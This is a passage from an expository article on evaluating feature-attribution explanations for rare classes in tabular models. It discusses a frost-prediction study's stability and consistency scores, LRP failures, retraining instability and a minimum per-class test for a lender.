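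The evidence is weakest for categorical features. Katakam's synthetic tables and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table contain only numeric features, and Bilodeau and colleagues left categorical features out of their questions. The main evidence on categorical features with known effects is still Koenen and Wright's simulations, in which every level of a feature was equally common.

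## Testing explanations of a rare class

Benchmarks usually give each method one score, averaged over all test rows. If a class makes up 1 per cent of those rows, its explanations can fail completely with little effect on the average.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a test scores each explanation between 0 and 1, and 1% of the rows are in the rare class. One method averages 0.95 on the common class and 0.20 on the rare one, so its overall average is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.94. Another averages 0.93 on both classes and ranks lower overall, although it is far better on the rare class. Even a drop from 1 to 0 on every rare row would lower the overall average by only 0.01.

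The lender therefore needs a separate score for defaulters. It should also score the defaulters the network caught separately from those it missed, because a method may explain the first group well and the second badly. The output being explained must be the same for every group, because explaining on-time payment for borrowers who paid on time does not test explanations of default.

### Predicting frost in Poland

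Few studies test attributions on a rare class in tabular data. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) did so in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, using a network that predicts frost. Each row contains eight numeric weather variables, converted to z-scores, for one Polish municipality on one spring or summer day between 2009 and 2024. The labels come from insurance policies and claims, and 1 per cent of the rows are frost events.

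The network has five linear layers, with ReLUs after the first four and a single sigmoid output. Vascotto and colleagues trained it with the focal loss, which reduces the influence of rows the network already predicts well:

$$L = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, $\gamma$ is 2.5, and $\alpha$, set to 0.75, adjusts for class imbalance. The factor $(1-p)^{2.5}$ is 0.18 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.003 when $p$ is 0.9.

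| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost rows | about 2,500 | about 450 | about 300 |
| Other rows | about 225,000 | about 45,000 | about 30,000 |
| F1 for frost | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| F1 for no frost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If precision and recall were equal on the test data, an F1 score of 0.51 would mean that the network caught about 153 of the 300 frosts and raised 147 false alarms. The score of 1.00 for the other class is almost no evidence that the network can detect frost, because a network that never predicted frost would get 0.995, which also rounds to 1.00.

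### Neighbours built from real days

To test stability, Vascotto and colleagues compare the explanation of a row with explanations of similar rows. They first divide the validation data into clusters of about ten rows and represent each cluster by its medoid, the real row closest to the others. For each test row, they find its cluster, choose one of the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own, and move the row slightly towards it:

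$$\tilde{x}_j = (1-\lambda)\,x_j + \lambda\,x_j^{M}$$

The step $\lambda$ is random and averages 0.05. If the medoid chosen for Ana were a 50-year-old who earns 4,000 euros a month, a typical neighbour would be 40.5 years old and earn 3,050 euros. The target is 100 such neighbours per row, and the method discards any that the network assigns to a different class.

Adding Gaussian noise instead made integrated gradients look less stable, and the scores shifted more for frost days than for other days. This suggests unrealistic neighbours are a bigger problem for the rare class. But Vascotto and colleagues don't give the size of the noise, so part of the shift could come from larger steps.

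The neighbours that Vascotto and colleagues generate may also be less suitable for frost days, because only one validation row in 100 is a frost and many of the medoids near a frost day are probably days without frost. The team chose its settings so that at least 95 per cent of the neighbours on the validation data kept their class. If that is an average over all rows, the filter could discard every neighbour of every frost day and still keep 99 per cent of the total.

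### Stability and consistency

The stability score of a row is the average rank correlation between its attributions $a(x)$ and those of its $n$ remaining neighbours:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\tilde{x}} \rho\big(a(x),\, a(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Vascotto and colleagues also average the neighbours' attributions, weighting each by the inverse of its distance $d$ from the row, so a neighbour half as far away counts twice as much:

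$$\bar{a}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\tilde{x}} a(\tilde{x})/d(x,\tilde{x})}{\sum_{\tilde{x}} 1/d(x,\tilde{x})}$$

This local averaging resembles SmoothGrad, but with neighbours based on real rows. The consistency score is the rank correlation between $a(x)$ and $\bar{a}(x)$. The table gives the average scores for frost events in per cent, with standard deviations across rows in brackets:

| Method | Stability | Consistency |
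|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 89.3 (8.4) | 97.6 (3.6) |
| DeepLIFT | 97.7 (2.3) | 99.4 (1.5) |
| LRP | 76.8 (15.7) | 89.9 (20.0) |
| Ensemble of the three | 79.0 (12.6) | 89.2 (13.7) |

The ensemble comes from an earlier paper by Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*. It ranks the features by absolute score under each method, takes a weighted average of the ranks, and penalises features whose sign differs between methods. Here it was much less stable than integrated gradients or DeepLIFT alone, because it includes LRP.

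High consistency adds little evidence, because averaging cancels differences between neighbours. Suppose three features score 3, 2 and 1 for the original input, 3, 1 and 2 for one neighbour, and 2, 3 and 1 for another neighbour at the same distance. Each neighbour's scores have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the original scores, so stability is 0.5. The neighbours' average scores are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which rank the features in the original order, so consistency is 1.

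### When LRP returns only zeros

LRP sometimes gave all eight weather variables a score of zero. Vascotto and colleagues call this a vanishing gradient problem. In the 2024 paper, they explain that the signal is lost while LRP passes the output score back through the layers.

How much survives depends on the propagation rule. Suppose a hidden unit has a relevance of 1 to share between two inputs, which contributed +2.0 and −1.9. Their sum is only 0.1, so dividing by it gives the inputs 20 and −19. Two common rules avoid such a small denominator:

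- The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs get 10 and −9.5, which sum to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. If that happened in each of five layers, only 3 per cent would remain.
- The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence. If it doubles them, the contributions become +4.0 and −1.9, and the inputs get about 1.9 and −0.9. All the relevance survives, but the split is different.

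For the frost data, Vascotto and colleagues chose the epsilon rule because it reduced the problem of empty explanations most. On the eight datasets in their 2024 paper, the gamma rule had reduced it most. Choosing a rule this way is sensible, but the rule that produces the fewest zeros may not describe the network best.

Ana's default scores keep their order however small the softmax makes them, but a zero vector has no order to recover, and rescaling it would mean dividing zero by zero.

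Rounding can make the two look alike. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, which makes the plain gradient of the probability zero. Computing the gradient of the logit instead restores the scores. If LRP still returns zeros when it starts from the logit, the lender should try another rule and check whether integrated gradients also return zeros for that borrower.

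Zero vectors also complicate the stability score, because a rank correlation with a list of identical numbers is undefined. Software may record the correlation as zero or drop the comparison, and dropping it hides the failure. Vascotto and colleagues don't explain how they handled these cases. The lender should count the zero vectors in each class separately.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

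A method that gave every row the same attributions would score 100 per cent on both stability and consistency, whatever the network did. DeepLIFT's 97.7 per cent is therefore not evidence that it describes the frost network better than integrated gradients does. Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge that stable explanations must also be meaningful, but their consistency score compares each method only with itself. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to integrated gradients, no matter how stable the attributions are.

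An unstable explanation can also be correct. If a small change in temperature raises the frost probability from 0.51 to 0.95, the predicted class stays the same, but the network may be relying on different variables. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability measures which largely ignore such changes in output can reveal weaknesses of the network rather than of the attribution method.

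The choice of neighbours also matters here. *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) compares each row with its nearest plausible counterfactuals, which are altered rows that receive a different prediction. The frost study discards these neighbours. For a borrower close to the boundary between default and repayment, the two tests could give very different results, and neither tests whether the explanation is faithful.

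As an external check, Vascotto and colleagues (2024) train three networks of different sizes and test whether the rows with stable explanations are also the rows on which the networks agree. Agreement can be misleading for a rare class, though, because all three networks may fail to predict the same frost.

Both scores in the frost study also use only the order of the features. Two explanations could have a rank correlation of 1 even if temperature scores twice as high as the next variable in one and 20 times as high in the other. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara simulated six ways to treat class imbalance and found that measures based on ranks agreed closely with one another about which treatments worked best. Their agreement with measures based on the size of the errors was weak or even negative.

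### Retraining with fewer positive cases

The frost study describes a single trained network, so it can't show whether retraining would change the explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested how class imbalance affects retrained models. They simulated ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and trained 30 models for each class ratio. For each of the 20 pairs of features within a group, they checked whether the models agreed on which feature was more important:

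| Ratio of the two classes | Unstable pairs | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 | 0.480 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:5 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:10 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |

The flip rate is the share of model pairs that rank the two features in opposite orders. It barely changed because it was already near its maximum. With 30 models there are 435 pairs, and at most 15 × 15 = 225 of them can disagree, so the maximum flip rate is 0.517. The rate of 0.480 in the balanced data corresponds to a split of 11 models against 19.

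The count of unstable pairs rose sharply, but it may include mild cases. Elsewhere in the paper, a pair counts as unstable if its flip rate exceeds 10 per cent. If the same threshold applies here, a pair is unstable even when only two of the 30 models disagree with the other 28, because they then differ in 56 of the 435 comparisons between models, or about 13 per cent.

Caraker and colleagues don't name the model or attribution method in their description of this experiment. Their other simulations and their code apply TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, to boosted trees built with XGBoost, so this experiment very probably did too. The result is therefore not direct evidence about gradient attributions in neural networks. The rankings also appear to be global, based on absolute scores averaged over the test rows, so they don't show what happened to explanations of individual rare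 cases.

The result depends on the strong correlation between features. When two features carry nearly the same information, models can rely on either one and predict about equally well. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a small class constrains this choice less. They don't state whether the total number of rows stayed fixed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having fewer rare cases. Each model also had a different split of training and test data, which probably contributed to the result. On a breast cancer dataset, 37 per cent of the feature pairs were unstable when the splits varied and 23 per cent when they didn't.

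Neural networks may be even less stable. On the same breast cancer data, 87 per cent of the pairs were unstable across 20 networks explained with KernelSHAP. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network and changed only the sampled background rows, 11 per cent were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining.

Such flips can change what a lender tells an applicant. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with correlated types of income, 25 boosted-tree models gave 43 per cent of rejected applicants different main reasons for rejection. But correlation alone doesn't cause flips. In real loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet every model ranked them in the same order because age was about three times as important.

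One remedy is to average the attributions of independently trained models, which *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) also recommends for boosted trees. This can take many models. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of 45 per cent with one model, 44 per cent with averages of five and 30 per cent with averages of 25. They report zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare with the first. An average over many networks also doesn't explain the particular network that scored Ana.

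### A minimum test for each class

The lender can run a basic test of its own with five parts.

**Enough examples.** If 24 of the lender's 30 held-out defaulters have stable explanations, the share is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 63 to 90 per cent. The lender can narrow this interval by dividing its data into five parts and training five networks, leaving out a different part each time. Each of the 150 defaulters then gets an explanation from a network that wasn't trained on them. A share of 80 per cent would then have an interval from about 73 to 86 per cent, but it would describe the training procedure rather than one network.

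The lender should retrain the model several times, each time with a new sample of rows and new starting weights. It should then explain each model's predictions for the same test borrowers, using the log-odds of default and a fixed baseline. Five models can reveal severe instability but easily miss moderate instability. If 10 per cent of all retrained models reverse the order of two particular features, all five models will show the usual order 59 per cent of the time. With 20 models, this falls to 12 per cent.

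Caraker and colleagues suggest dividing the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error and accepting the order if the result exceeds 1.96. This tests the order of the averages but doesn't measure how reliable a single model is. With 25 models and normally distributed differences, a pair can barely pass the test even though about 35 per cent of single models reverse its order. The lender should therefore report the flip rate directly, separately for defaulters and other borrowers.

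To generate realistic neighbours, the lender can build medoids from defaulters and other borrowers separately, so that defaulters move towards other defaulters. For occupation, it can follow the 2024 paper and sometimes copy the medoid's category, which never creates a mixture of categories. Vascotto and colleagues also reduce each one-hot feature to a single score before computing rank correlations, because the zeros for absent categories would otherwise affect the result. The lender should report how many neighbours the filter discards in each class. With three features and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the lender should also compare the sizes of the scores.

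**A removal test.** The lender replaces the highest-ranked feature with a typical value and records the change in the log-odds of default. The result needs a comparison with randomly chosen features, because replacing almost anything can make a defaulter look more ordinary. For Ben, who has a 0.64 probability of default, all three replacements lower the log-odds:

| Replacement | Fall in Ben's log-odds of default |
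|---|---|
| Income of 2,500 euros instead of 1,000 | 2.4 |
| Age of 45 instead of 22 | 1.4 |
| Employee instead of self-employed | 0.9 |

Replacing a randomly chosen feature would lower them by 1.6 on average, so a method that ranks income first beats chance by 0.8, not 2.4. Sridhar and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that attributions can fail removal tests when replacing features pushes a model's predictions towards one class. If features are correlated, the lender should replace them together as well as one at a time, since changing only one may produce data that describe an unlikely borrower.

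The standard deviations in the frost table describe differences between rows, not the uncertainty of the average. If rows were independent, the 95 per cent range for LRP's average stability would be about ±1.8 percentage points with 300 frost rows and ±5.6 points with 30. The true range is likely to be wider because one cold night can affect many municipalities, so frost rows are probably not independent. Resampling whole nights instead of single rows would account for this. The lender can likewise resample borrowers within each class, keeping each person's loans together, and resample the retrained models at the same time.
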